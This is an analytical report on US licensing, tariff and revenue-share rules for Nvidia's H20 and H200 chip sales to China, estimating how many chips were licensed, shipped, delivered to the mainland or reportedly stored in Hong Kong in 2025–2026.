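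Kress said in November that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Competition was probably the smaller cause. Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first months of 2025, and domestic chips are unlikely to have replaced nearly all of that demand within half a year. Some buyers may also have been waiting for a better chip, since Trump had said in August that he might allow a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing's guidance best explains why the collapse was so sudden. The lack of a regulation on the revenue share may have slowed deliveries, but Nvidia sold some chips without one.

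Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its official revenue outlook for the quarter, even as Kress described billions of dollars in possible sales. An outlook commits a company to its investors in a way that a remark about possible sales does not, and Nvidia knew about its customers' orders, which outsiders did not. An outsider who treated the omission as a forecast of roughly zero H20 sales to China would have been nearly right.

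Nvidia published its actual H20 sales figure for the quarter, $50 million, on November 19. That was only 24 days after the quarter ended and about three months after the first licenses. Nvidia called H20 sales "insignificant" in its quarterly report, but it may have published the figure anyway because investors had heard in August that it might reach $5 billion.

### Whether payments to the Treasury could have served as a count

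A working revenue share would have created a second record of H20 sales, outside Nvidia's accounts. The calculation is

number of chips = payments ÷ 0.15 ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia would have owed $7.5 million on sales of $50 million, and dividing that payment by 0.15 and then by $12,000 gives the same 4,200 chips. The Treasury publishes its receipts every month, so the payment could have appeared before Nvidia's quarterly results. It would also have been a useful check on Nvidia's own figures, because the government received the money and would have reported it separately.

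For this to work, the Treasury would have had to report the payments on a separate line, because federal receipts exceed $5 trillion a year and $7.5 million would be undetectable in any broader category. Even a separate line would not have shown how many H20s were sold if it combined Nvidia's payments with AMD's. The rate also became uncertain once officials expected "15% or more". If the true rate had been 20 percent, an analyst who assumed 15 would have overcounted the chips by a third. And because the share was due on Nvidia's sales, the payments could at best have measured the shipped volume.

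Treasury receipts would probably have been a misleading measure of H20 sales. If Nvidia did what Teter says he told the administration it would do, the Treasury received nothing from the H20, and an analyst relying on its receipts would have wrongly concluded that no licensed chips had been sold.

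## The H200 licensing rule and its 25 percent charge

The government issued no regulation for the 15 percent share of 2025, but for the H200 it wrote a licensing rule and imposed a 25 percent tariff. Licensed H200 sales therefore produce license applications, laboratory certificates, US customs entries and export filings, but the public can see very little of this paperwork.

### From the announcement to the rule

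President Trump announced the policy on Truth Social on December 8, 2025. He wrote that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America" (quoted in TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China*, 2025). He added that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively".

Trump did not say who would pay the 25 percent charge, on what amount, or under which law. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) called it a surcharge, while Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) called it a fee. Reuters also noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, so the decision might not lead to any sales.

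The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule five weeks later, on January 13, 2026, and Trump signed a tariff proclamation the next day. Both took effect on January 15. The BIS rule contains no charge, and the proclamation does not mention China. Together they produce the policy Trump announced only because a chip bound for China has to comply with both.

### Which chips and buyers qualify

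The rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, about three quarters of each limit. The rule cites it as an example, along with AMD's MI325X, a faster chip.

The buyer must be in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in a third country, BIS still reviews the application with a presumption of denial. So ByteDance could get a license for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for H200s in Malaysia.

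Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a license, because BIS and other agencies still decide on each application. That review may be less independent than the rule's text suggests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that in some cases he told them to approve exports over other departments' objections, and attributes this detail to two of The Information's three unnamed sources. If those two sources are right, an approval does not show that every agency considered the buyer safe.

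### The cap tied to US sales

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to U.S. customers for domestic use. The rule's introduction states this cap in units, while the binding text states it in TPP. The two versions give the same answer for a single model, because every H200 has the same TPP, but they could differ if one application covered several models.

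The US total covers sales from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. This raises the cap for an older chip like the H200, because all its past American sales count. A chip designed for China, such as the H20, would have a cap close to zero if it had hardly any US customers.

To apply for a license, Nvidia must tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped for use in the United States. That number would be useful to outsiders, but it goes into a confidential license file.

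The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. BIS can check order books for delays, but lost capacity is harder to verify because it depends on what a manufacturer such as TSMC would otherwise have produced.

### Tests and checks on customers

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample that it selects from the batch. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application.

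The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the tests would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical specifications. The rule also does not require the certificate to state how many chips the shipment contains, so a complete set of certificates would show how many shipments had left, but not necessarily how many chips.

The checks on customers cover both the buyer and anyone who will use the chips over a network:

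- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user will get remote access.
- The buyer describes how it screens its own customers and how it protects the site.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- A cloud provider must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the license, unless BIS agrees.

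Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and Nvidia passes it on. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate. The rule requires no further report once the chips have arrived, although BIS could require one as a condition of a particular license. A list of users that was accurate in March could therefore be out of date by June without anyone missing a deadline in the rule.

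### Why the chips pass through the United States

The favorable review applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026), BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they are shipped from abroad. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a licensed chip travels to the United States, undergoes the test and then leaves for Hong Kong or the mainland.

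The tariff explains this detour better than testing alone, because an American laboratory could have tested samples in Taiwan. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip when it enters the country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route as a way for the government to collect its 25 percent.

Trump imposed the tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for US data centers, research, repairs, startups, public agencies and several other American uses. The tariff therefore falls mostly on chips that will be re-exported. *President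 Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a duty on imports "not intended for use in the United States".

Importers can often get a duty refunded when they re-export the goods, which is called drawback, but the proclamation prohibits this. Importers can also avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, an area inside the country that customs law treats as outside it. The BIS rule seems to prevent this too, because it requires the test to take place in the "customs territory of the United States".

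The tariff covers a narrower range of chips than the licensing rule. Its annex, also in the Federal Register (2026), sets two windows:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Window that contains the H200 | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Second window, for faster chips | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |
| Limits for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 18,000 could qualify for a license and owe no duty. The tariff's performance ranges closely match the products named in the licensing policy, which supports the view that officials designed the tariff to collect Trump's 25 percent rather than to protect American chipmakers.

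### The approved buyers and the licensed ceiling

In February 2026 the US government licensed small amounts of H200s for specific Chinese customers. Three people briefed on the licenses told Reuters that it had cleared about ten companies by May, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The approved companies included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, and each could buy up to 75,000 chips.

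In August the Financial Times gave a higher limit of up to 100,000 chips per company, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. BIS may have raised the limits between the two reports, or one set of sources may have been wrong. The licensed ceiling follows from a simple multiplication:

| Limit per company | Ceiling for ten companies | US shipments needed under the 50 percent cap |
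|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (Reuters, May) | 750,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 100,000 (Financial Times, August) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

One million H200s would equal nearly 7 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the world in January 2026. They would have almost five times the combined speed of the roughly 1.4 million H20s that Nvidia shipped before the April 2025 ban.

The last column gives a rough test of the reported limits. If Nvidia had shipped fewer than 2 million H200s for use in the United States, the cap would not let it export the full million. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the US shipment figure that Nvidia must give BIS.

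The number of buyers is also uncertain. In July, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show* named two more licensed H200 buyers, a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and the server maker Maginfra. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft had permission to use AMD chips. If the two newly named H200 buyers were in addition to the original ten and had the same limit of 100,000 chips, the ceiling would be 1.2 million. But some allowances may overlap. If Lenovo holds a license for chips it will resell to Alibaba, and Alibaba holds its own license, adding the two could overstate how many chips the final users want.

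One million is best read as the most that ten companies could buy under the reported terms. It is a poor forecast of deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible even though the group of licensed buyers was growing.

### What the tariff would yield

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25 percent duty on those sales would be $600 million if all the products were H200s and their customs value equaled their selling price.

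The second assumption is doubtful. Trump promised 25 percent of sales, but an import duty applies to the value declared to customs. That value is normally based on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the United States, not on Nvidia's later sale to a Chinese customer. If Nvidia imports chips it has bought from a manufacturer, the declared value could be closer to its production cost. The price to the Chinese customer might also already include the duty.

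| Basis for the customs value | Customs value | Duty at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full selling price | $2.40 billion | $600 million |
| Selling price minus the duty included in it | $1.92 billion | $480 million |
| Production cost, at Nvidia's average margin in early 2025 | $0.69 billion | $172 million |

The production-cost row is only illustrative, because the H200's margin may differ from the company's average. Still, the range is too wide to count chips reliably from tariff receipts. An analyst who saw $172 million in duty and assumed it was a quarter of the selling price would infer sales of $690 million, less than a third of the true amount.

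Receipts and revenue can also fall in different quarters. The importer owes the duty when the chips enter the United States, while Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers them. A chip that entered before January 15, 2026, and later went to China would add to revenue but not to receipts.

### Who holds the records

The rule and the tariff create a record at nearly every step, and most of these records end up with the US government.

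| Step | Record | Who holds it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Technical specifications, US shipments, evidence of supply | Nvidia and BIS | The chip's published specifications |
| Customer checks | Screening and security measures, list of remote users | Buyer, Nvidia and BIS | Nothing |
| Decision | License with its quantity and conditions | Nvidia, BIS and reviewing agencies | Leaks and official remarks |
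| Import | Customs entry and duty payment | Importer and US customs | Totals that mix many products |
| Laboratory test | Certificate for each shipment | Laboratory, Nvidia and BIS | Nothing |
| Export | Electronic export filing | Exporter and US government | Totals that mix many products |

An official with access to all these files could follow a shipment from Taiwan to the Chinese buyer. But the public learned the names of the licensed companies from unnamed sources and leaked documents, up to several months after the first license.

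Congressional testimony is another source of information on shipments. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his "very small quantity" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. His testimony was useful because his agency holds the license files and the laboratory certificates. But he gave it six months after the rule took effect, and neither phrase can be converted into a number of chips.

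Neither the BIS rule nor the proclamation requires regular public figures. The BIS rule does not require reports to Congress. The proclamation directed the commerce secretary to update the president by July 1, 2026, on the market for chips used in US data centers, but it does not require the update to cover exports to China or to be published.

### Trade statistics as a trace

A chip that enters the United States and leaves again should appear twice in American trade statistics, once as an import and once as a re-export, meaning a foreign-made product that leaves the country essentially unchanged. Export control law uses "re-export" differently, for a shipment from one foreign country to another, which the January rule still discourages. An analyst who looks only at exports of American-made goods will therefore miss an H200 from Taiwan that leaves the United States after passing its test,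 even though BIS treats it as an export.

H200s cannot be separated from other goods in the published categories, because the three codes that cover them (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) also cover ordinary computers and parts. Quantities do not help, because a server containing eight H200s can count as one machine.

The import figures are a particularly poor way to detect these sales. Sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter amount to $800 million a month. Nvidia's data center computing revenue was already about $11 billion a month in early 2025, much of it from American customers, whose chips and servers enter under the same codes. An extra $800 million a month could easily go unnoticed among those imports, especially if importers declare a value well below the selling price.

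Licensed chips may be easier to detect in re-exports to China and Hong Kong. US controls keep most advanced AI chips out of that trade, so a new flow worth hundreds of millions of dollars a month could stand out against earlier months. An analyst would have to combine the figures for both destinations, because chips bound for the mainland may be recorded under Hong Kong. A sudden rise would suggest that licensed chips were moving, but other computer equipment could also cause one, and the figures would not give a reliable count.

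US customs officers can tell H200s from office servers at the border because the proclamation created special tariff headings. Chips that fall within the performance windows and owe the duty enter under heading 9903.79.01. Importers of ordinary computers under the three broad codes use 9903.79.02 to show that their goods fall outside the windows. Seven more headings cover the exempt American uses. Monthly trade statistics normally group goods by their ordinary codes, so they don't show these distinctions.

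A published monthly total for heading 9903.79.01 would be the best public measure of the licensed trade, much closer than any of the broad codes. It would still include some other chips. AMD's MI325X also falls under the heading, as would some H200s that stay in the United States, because the exemption for US data centers covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

### Arguments for and against the policy

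Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Supporters argue that sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers working with American hardware, but this depends on Beijing's cooperation. The same article reports Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise's view that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. If Chinese companies cannot buy many H200s, the policy brings few of the promised benefits but also does less of the harm its critics fear.

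Those critics want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead in AI. Supporters can reply that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that the cap holds China to half the American quantity. Since the United States also buys Blackwell chips, which the cap leaves out, its lead would be larger than two to one. But the cap applies to each product separately, so if AMD sells the MI325X to China, that chip has its own 50 percent allowance. The cap also protects the American lead better than it limits what Chinese developers can do, because a country short of advanced chips could gain a great deal from a million H200s even if the United States had many more.

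Critics of the safeguards have a strong case, because the checks on remote users rely on information from the buyer. The lists of remote users at least give investigators names to check, which they would not have for smuggled chips. Exporters complain that the safeguards are too demanding. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns of new compliance burdens and of the risk that comes with signing the certifications. BIS estimated that about 100 additional applications a year would take 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That can hardly include the time needed to collect security plans and user lists from a Chinese cloud company.

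The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent share, but its national security rationale is weak. The proclamation cites American dependence on imported chips as the threat, but an H200 bound for China does not increase that dependence, and it enters the country mainly because the BIS rule requires it to. A challenger could argue that the two measures together amount to a tax on exports, which the Constitution bans. The government could answer that the duty applies to an import, before any export takes place, and so falls outside the ban. That answer fits the tariff's form better than its purpose, since the government gains revenue from each H200 it licenses for China and so has a financial reason to approve more of them.

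## The H200 deliveries of 2026

Nvidia began delivering H200s to China by mid-July 2026 and had stopped by November 17. Its licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25 and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. At an assumed $27,000 per chip, those sales amount to roughly 90,000 to 120,000 chips, compared with the 750,000 to 1 million that US licenses reportedly allowed. Beijing let small batches into the mainland and wanted buyers to keep the rest outside.

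### From the first licenses to the first deliveries

The US granted the first licenses in February, but Reuters reported in May that Nvidia had not yet delivered an H200 to any of the approved companies. The table lists what outsiders learned from then on.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | How it became public | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | About ten companies have US licenses, but none has received a chip | Unnamed sources in Reuters | Licensed and shipped |
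| July | Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 chips, for training | Unconfirmed press report | Import permission |
| July 14 | "Very few" H200s have shipped | Kessler's testimony to Congress | Shipped |
| August 18 | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 | Two unnamed people in the Financial Times | Landed |
| August 26 | H200 sales to China were under 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to July 26 | Kress, on Nvidia's earnings call | Shipped |
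| November | Several internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 | Unnamed sources in Reuters | Probably landed |
| November 17 | Licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, and shipments have ended | Kress, on Nvidia's earnings call | Shipped |

Kessler and Kress spoke on the record, but only about chips that Nvidia had shipped. Everything in the table about chips entering the mainland comes from unnamed newspaper sources.

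The new American tests and customer checks may explain part of the wait before the first delivery. The Chinese government also restricted H200 imports after Washington eased its licensing policy in January, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A company with a US license but no import permission had little reason to hurry.

Kessler's testimony on July 14 was the first official statement that chips were being shipped. He called the exports "minimal" and said, as quoted by Quaggin, that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" had taken place. "Equivalents" presumably includes comparable chips from other companies, such as AMD's MI325X, so the number of H200s was at most the small total he described.

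He had a motive to make the trade sound small, because the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, was attacking the approvals. But his listeners could check part of his account, because the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to AsiaOne. His account was probably accurate on the day he gave it, but it was soon out of date, since Nvidia sold at least $2.4 billion of licensed products in the next 15 weeks.

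The July report of a possible 200,000-chip limit is much weaker evidence. It concerned what Beijing might permit later, so those chips cannot be counted as delivered. Even if the report was correct, the limit would have let in at most about a quarter of the chips that the United States had licensed.

### The first 20,000 chips and the August disclosure

On August 18, the Financial Times published the first numbers for chips on the mainland. It reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks and that a few other technology companies could soon get similar batches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

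Eight days later, Kress told investors that H200 sales to Chinese customers had made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to July 26. The Chinese business outlet Caixin noted, in *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026), that this was her first figure for the Chinese market in several quarters. Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for that quarter, so the H200 sales were below $890 million, or fewer than about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each.

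That figure is a ceiling. Sales as low as $10 million would also have been "less than 1 percent". It still allows a rough check on the Financial Times's figure of 20,000 chips. At $27,000 each, they would have cost $540 million, or 0.6 percent of data center revenue, which is under the ceiling. But some of them may have shipped after July 26, which would put them in the next quarter. If all 20,000 shipped by then, most must have left in the 12 days after Kessler's testimony, unless he considered many thousands of chips trivial.

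Kress also said that Nvidia earned a lower gross margin on its Hopper shipments than across all its products, where the margin was 75 percent. This bears on who pays the 25 percent US tariff. If Nvidia absorbed a duty worth a quarter of the selling price, a 75 percent margin would fall to 50 percent. Her remark is consistent with Nvidia bearing some of the duty, but an older chip could also have a lower margin because it sells for less.

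### How Beijing rations the chips

Chinese regulators approve H200 imports case by case, and most of each company's US allowance must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The batches reported so far were about 10,000 chips per company, a tenth of the 100,000 that the United States reportedly allows each.

Regulators have told companies that they can ship the other chips to Hong Kong. Hong Kong is one of the few destinations acceptable to both governments, because the US licensing rule discourages sales to Chinese companies' data centers in third countries.

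Beijing is rationing H200s mainly to support domestic chipmakers, according to the Financial Times. Each H200 in a mainland data center can replace an order for Chinese chips, and a young chip industry needs those orders to pay for factories and better designs. The policy works like an import quota, except that Beijing decides company by company.

The second reason is to depend less on American technology. This argument has become stronger, because a company that had planned its data centers around Nvidia's Hopper chips would have lost its supply twice in 19 months. The US government cut off the H20 without a grace period in April 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper products in November 2026 without explaining why.

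Beijing has reason to admit some H200s, since a complete ban would slow China's AI developers. AsiaOne notes that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power. Rationing makes more sense if domestic chips are better suited to inference than to training. Caixin reported in August that the Chinese developer Zhipu had used domestic chips for all the inference in the trial of a new model. A limit that reserved H200s for training, as the July report described, would help developers where domestic chips are weakest and leave the inference market to Chinese suppliers.

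A batch of 10,000 H200s can do as much arithmetic per second as about 67,000 H20s and fills 1,250 eight-chip servers. That is useful for training, but xAI already had 20 times as many Hopper chips in June 2025.

According to James's headline, the deliveries are "already too late for Nvidia" because homemade chips have cornered the Chinese market. That looks overstated given sales in the following months. Customers bought $2.4 billion of Hopper products in one quarter even though Beijing was discouraging the purchases, and Beijing would not need to ration the chips if nobody wanted them. The headline may still prove right in the longer term, since the policy is meant to make domestic chips good enough to replace Nvidia's.

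### The November disclosure

Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive as well as its chief financial officer, told investors on the next earnings call, on November 17, that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the quarter to October 25. She said "we are no longer shipping" them. The sales were 2.2 percent of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, and at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's licensed sales.

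Investors had no official warning that sales would be so large. In August Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108 billion, assuming no revenue from data center computing in China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) noted at the time that the company had started shipping the chips but left them out of its forecast. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the sales to China made up almost a third of the $7.8 billion difference.

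A year earlier, leaving out Chinese sales had made for an accurate forecast, because H20 sales to China then came to only $50 million. The two cases suggest that Nvidia leaves Chinese sales out when it cannot count on them, even if it expects some. When it gave the August forecast, the quarter was already a month old and chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. Outsiders should therefore not read a zero in the outlook as an upper limit on sales to China.

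Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter after October 25 and again assumes no data center computing revenue from China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. This forecast is more credible than the last one because Kress also said that shipments had ended.

### From revenue to H200s

Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200 in China, so the table uses $27,000 as a working assumption and shows the effect of prices from $20,000 to $32,000.

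| Quarter | Licensed sales | Chips at $32,000 | Chips at $27,000 | Chips at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 27 to July 26 | Under $0.89 billion | Under 28,000 | Under 33,000 | Under 45,000 |
| July 27 to October 25 | $2.4 billion | 75,000 | 89,000 | 120,000 |
| Both | $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion | 75,000–103,000 | 89,000–122,000 | 120,000–165,000 |

The table's best single estimate for the second quarter is about 89,000 chips, or nearly 1,000 a day. That is fewer chips and less money than in the rush for H20s in early 2025, but more computing power. The $2.4 billion of H200s was equivalent to about 89,000 H100s, compared with about 57,000 for the $4.6 billion of H20s.

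These counts assume that all the revenue came from H200s. According to Caixin, Kress spoke of H200 products in August. In November she used the broader phrase "Hopper data center products". That phrase could also cover licensed H20s, complete servers, or boards that hold eight chips and the parts that link them.

If the $2.4 billion included H20 sales, Nvidia would have sold more chips, but with less combined speed. For example, if $200 million came from H20s at $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 81,000 H200s and 17,000 H20s. Those 98,000 chips would have the combined speed of only 84,000 H100s. If the revenue included servers, and a tenth of it paid for parts other than the chips, the total would be 80,000 H200s instead of 89,000.

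The tariff could also distort the calculation. If Nvidia charged $27,000 per chip and added 25% to cover the duty, each chip would bring in $33,750, and $2.4 billion would pay for about 71,000 chips. The range of 75,000 to 120,000 is still a fair guide, though the true figure could be slightly lower.

Nvidia's full quarterly report might narrow the range, but Nvidia did not release it with the results. Seyfferth (2026) reported on November 19, in *Nvidia reicht Quartalsbericht bei der SEC erst später ein*, that the company was filing it later than usual. A breakdown of revenue by customers' headquarters would not be enough, for the same reason it was a poor guide to H20 sales in 2025.

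### How many of the chips reached the mainland

The most reliable figure for chips on the mainland is still the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 18. In November, Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Those chips probably include the same 20,000, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The Reuters report is also less precise about where the chips were, because a company can obtain a chip in Hong Kong.

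If "several" means three to five companies, and all their chips crossed the border, 30,000 to 50,000 chips reached the mainland. Nvidia had shipped 89,000 to 122,000 by October 25, at $27,000 each, so between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the chips would have reached the mainland.

Nearly all of the roughly ten companies with US licenses may have received chips. Ten companies with 10,000 chips each would have 100,000, which is within the range of Nvidia's shipments. But the licensed companies included distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, which are not internet companies, so Reuters was probably not describing all ten. Some licensed buyers may also have brought in chips that no newspaper reported.

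The remaining chips could be in Hong Kong, in a server factory or on their way to a buyer. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, several times the number implied by Nvidia's licensed sales revenue at any price in the table. Both sets of figures show more chips shipped than landed, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which set is right.

Nobody has published a count of H200s running in mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent already ran large data centers, so the chips delivered in August could have been in use by November, but neither company has confirmed receiving them.

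### Proposed explanations for the halt

Kress was describing a halt that had already happened, although some outlets ran headlines saying that Nvidia "will stop selling" the chips. She did not say why the company had stopped shipping them or whether it would resume in later quarters. Journalists and Nvidia's chair have pointed to several possible causes, which may overlap.

One is the change of leadership. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China. On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. But Kress had been chief financial officer throughout the months of rising sales, so the change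 at the top was only partial.

Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed first chair, gave a broader reason, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The remark does not mention the H200 and could refer to pressure from Washington, Beijing or both.

A narrower explanation is political scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese sales, which could make even a fully licensed shipment more trouble than it was worth. The company could afford to give up the business, which brought in about 2 percent of its revenue.

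New US export rules are another candidate. The government issued them on November 16, a day before the call, but they concern data centers abroad, not licensed sales to China. They could have affected the H200 trade only indirectly, for example if Nvidia took them as a sign that Washington was about to become stricter in general.

The last explanation is Beijing's import policy. Once a company has filled its mainland allowance, further H200s are worth less to it because it must keep them in Hong Kong. Orders could stop for this reason without any decision by Nvidia, much as H20 orders did in 2025. But the same restrictions were already in force in August, and they did not prevent $2.4 billion of sales by late October.

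Kress did not give the date of the last shipment, which would help to distinguish between these accounts. If Nvidia stopped shipping before Huang resigned, neither the new management nor the scrutiny that followed could have been the original cause. If it stopped afterward, while Chinese orders were still open, a shortage of buyers is a less likely explanation. The outlook does not show when shipments stopped, because Nvidia also assumed no Chinese revenue in August, when it was already shipping the chips.

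## The H200 chips reported in storage in Hong Kong

In early November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. At $27,000 each, that is nearly seven times the number of chips implied by Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 25. If the stock exists, Nvidia cannot yet have counted most of it as revenue from licensed sales. The size is plausible, because in August the Financial Times described a similar number of H200s in Nvidia's own inventory, but it is harder to explain how so many of them could have reached Hong Kong.

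### Who told Reuters what

The Reuters article, which AsiaOne republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), relies on unnamed sources throughout, and some of its claims have more support than others.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong | Two people |
| Beijing has let in some H200s in recent months | Three people |
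| Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 | One of those three |
| Small quantities have moved through intermediaries and indirect routes | Three people |
| An eight-chip H200 server costs more than 6 million yuan on the mainland | One person |

Nobody confirmed the stock on the record. The Hong Kong government, two Chinese government bodies, Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to requests for comment. The article does not say who owns the chips or when they arrived.

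### The stock against sales and permissions

At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 25. Even at $20,000 each, they would be worth five times those sales.

Chips that Nvidia had sold but Beijing had not let in can account for only a small part of the reported stock. Nvidia had shipped roughly 90,000 to 120,000 H200s by October 25, and perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 of them had reached the mainland. That leaves 40,000 to 90,000 outside the mainland, or 7 to 15 percent of the reported stock. At the quarter's average pace, deliveries between October 25 and the Reuters report would have added only about 11,000.

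The stock is also larger than any total that Beijing has reportedly agreed to admit. In January, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could together import more than 400,000, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. The conditions were still under discussion, and one source said they were so restrictive that the companies were not placing orders. In July, The Information put the possible total below 200,000. This figure probably replaced the January one, although the two add up to about 600,000. Anyone who moved 600,000 chips to Hong Kong was therefore betting that Beijing would admit many more than it had agreed to.

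### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What outsiders should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Nvidia still owns most of the chips | A large inventory, with no matching revenue until the chips are sold |
| The sources mistook orders or licensed allowances for stock | Few H200s in Hong Kong and no unusual trade |
| The chips came from outside the licensed program | Nvidia revenue under other countries, and owners with little reason to wait for Beijing |
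| The figure is simply wrong | Trade and sales that fit a much smaller stock |

### Chips that Nvidia still owns

A company records revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer. Nvidia's licensed sales therefore exclude chips in its own warehouses and chips held on consignment, where a server maker takes delivery but Nvidia keeps ownership until a later sale. If Lenovo had bought H200s outright, they would count as sold even if no cloud company had taken them yet.

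The best evidence for this explanation is an August report in the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's account of it, Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Adding the 40,000 to 90,000 that Nvidia had sold but Beijing had not let in gives 540,000 to 590,000, close to the Reuters figure. The match is less exact than it looks, because some of the chips sold in the autumn probably came from that stock, and new production may have refilled it. The two reports may also rely on some of the same sources.

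Nvidia's reported inventories are large enough to include such a stock. Nvidia (2026) reported total inventories of $31.6 billion on July 26, up from $21.4 billion in January. At the company's average margins, an H200 that sells for $27,000 would cost about $6,750 to $7,750 to make. Half a million of them would make up $3.4 billion to $3.9 billion, or 11 to 12 percent, of the July total.

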